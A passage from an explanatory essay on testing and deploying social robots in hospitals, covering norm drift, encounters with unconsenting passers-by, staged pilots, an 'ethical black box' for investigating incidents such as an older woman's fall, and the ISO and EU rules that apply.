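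Updating the norm base doesn't solve the problem that robots can change norms themselves. Coggins and Steinert cite research suggesting that people who get used to giving orders to voice assistants can become curt with other people. If everyone on a ward starts talking curtly because the robot responds best to short commands, the updated norm base will record curtness as the local custom. The hospital should survey the ward's norms before the first robot arrives, so that it can at least detect the change.

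### People who haven't volunteered

Participants in a test have agreed to meet a robot and usually know what they are supposed to do with it. Tisserand, Stephenson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling the thread* that this changes which norms people follow. Participants try to meet the experimenter's expectations and may persist through failures that would make a passer-by walk away.

Tisserand and colleagues recorded a Pepper robot greeting people in a university library, where visitors could ignore it. When Pepper asked whether it could help, many hesitated before saying yes. One told a friend that they didn't know what to ask. Another, after hearing that Pepper could give information or directions, ordered a coffee. In ordinary conversation, an offer of help assumes that the other person might need some, but these visitors didn't know what the robot was for. A laboratory participant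 with a list of questions would have found the same offer normal. The researchers suggest that designers could drop the offer.

This criticism applies to a physical robot in a laboratory as much as to a virtual one. It also matters for consent, because a visitor who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has not agreed to the encounter and may have nowhere else to walk, whereas a participant can take off the headset. The hospital should tell people that it is trying out a robot and give patients an easy way to ask for a nurse instead.

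### From a spare room to the whole hospital

The physical trial in the spare room comes first, with staff playing the patients. It measures the simulator's error and exposes faults in the motors, sensors and microphones before the robot works with real patients.

After the simulator, the hospital can run a supervised pilot on one ward, with a nurse beside the robot who can stop it. The hospital should count each violation the nurse prevents as a violation, because the robot will later work without her. At 200 visits a day, a month without any violations would at best put an upper bound of about 1 in 2,000 visits on the violation rate. Patients may also behave differently because the nurse is there. They may answer her instead of the robot, so she should watch from farther away in the last part of the pilot.

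The next step is a limited release of one or two unsupervised robots. If a fault that the pilot missed occurs once in 1,000 visits, and complaints take a week to reach the engineers, one robot would produce the fault once or twice in that week, while 20 robots would produce it about 28 times. Starting small gives the hospital time to react only if patients' complaints reach someone who can stop the robots.

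### Investigating what goes wrong

*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an "ethical black box" for social robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It continuously stores sensor readings and the robot's internal state, and can store how the robot reached its decisions. Investigators compare this record with what witnesses and experts say, then recommend changes to the robot or to how people work with it.

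To practise, Webb and colleagues had participants play witnesses to an invented accident. Rose lives in a community for older people, and a neighbour finds her on the floor with bruised legs. Her robot is moving back and forth beside her. It hasn't raised the alarm, and it seems unable to connect to the internet.

A simulator could have caught the missing alarm if engineers had cut the virtual robot's connection while a simulated person lay on the floor. The cause of Rose's bruises would have been harder to catch. The robot may have knocked her over or bumped into her after she fell, and a simulator would reveal the second fault only if someone had thought to include a person lying down. Physical trials would be better at finding other faults, such as Spot's failure to detect glass. A simulator would also have missed the visitor who ordered a coffee from Pepper, because a scripted visitor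 would have asked for directions.

For norm violations, the recorder should store the context the robot identified, the norms it applied and the answer it registered. If the robot misheard "no" as "yes", the record would show "yes", so investigators also need Ms Jones's account. A short sound recording would show what she said, though it raises privacy questions on a ward.

Engineers can then rebuild the incident in the simulator. If the virtual robot makes the same mistake, they have a new test scene. If it behaves well, the simulator probably lacks whatever caused the mistake, and its earlier results for similar scenes deserve less trust.

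### What standards and the law require

The main international safety standard for robots of this kind, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and its revision was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the revision as covering hazards and physical contact between people and robots in personal and commercial use. The description mentions neither social norms nor simulation. The revision also excludes medical applications, so a hospital should find out early whether carrying medication counts as one.

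Robots that work in the street may also need other rules, because a 2024 draft of the revision contained no requirements for taking part in road traffic (iTeh Standards, *Robotics*). Another standard, covering safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in April 2026 (ISS, *Robotics — Safety requirements*).

A new EU Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, it also addresses software, autonomous systems and AI, and the EU's AI Act may apply to the same machine, for example if a vision system detects people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amends the Machinery Regulation so that it fits better with the AI Act.

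Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists the ISO 13482 revision as related to the Machinery Regulation but doesn't mark it as harmonised, meaning cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following the revised standard therefore may not satisfy the regulation, and simulated trials may not count as evidence of compliance with either.

A robot could presumably meet safety requirements like these and still enter Ms Jones's room without a word. A hospital can try to prevent this by specifying in the purchase contract which norms the robot must follow, the maximum violation rate for each, and the physical trials that will measure those rates. It can also reject simulated results unless the manufacturer shows how closely they have matched physical ones.
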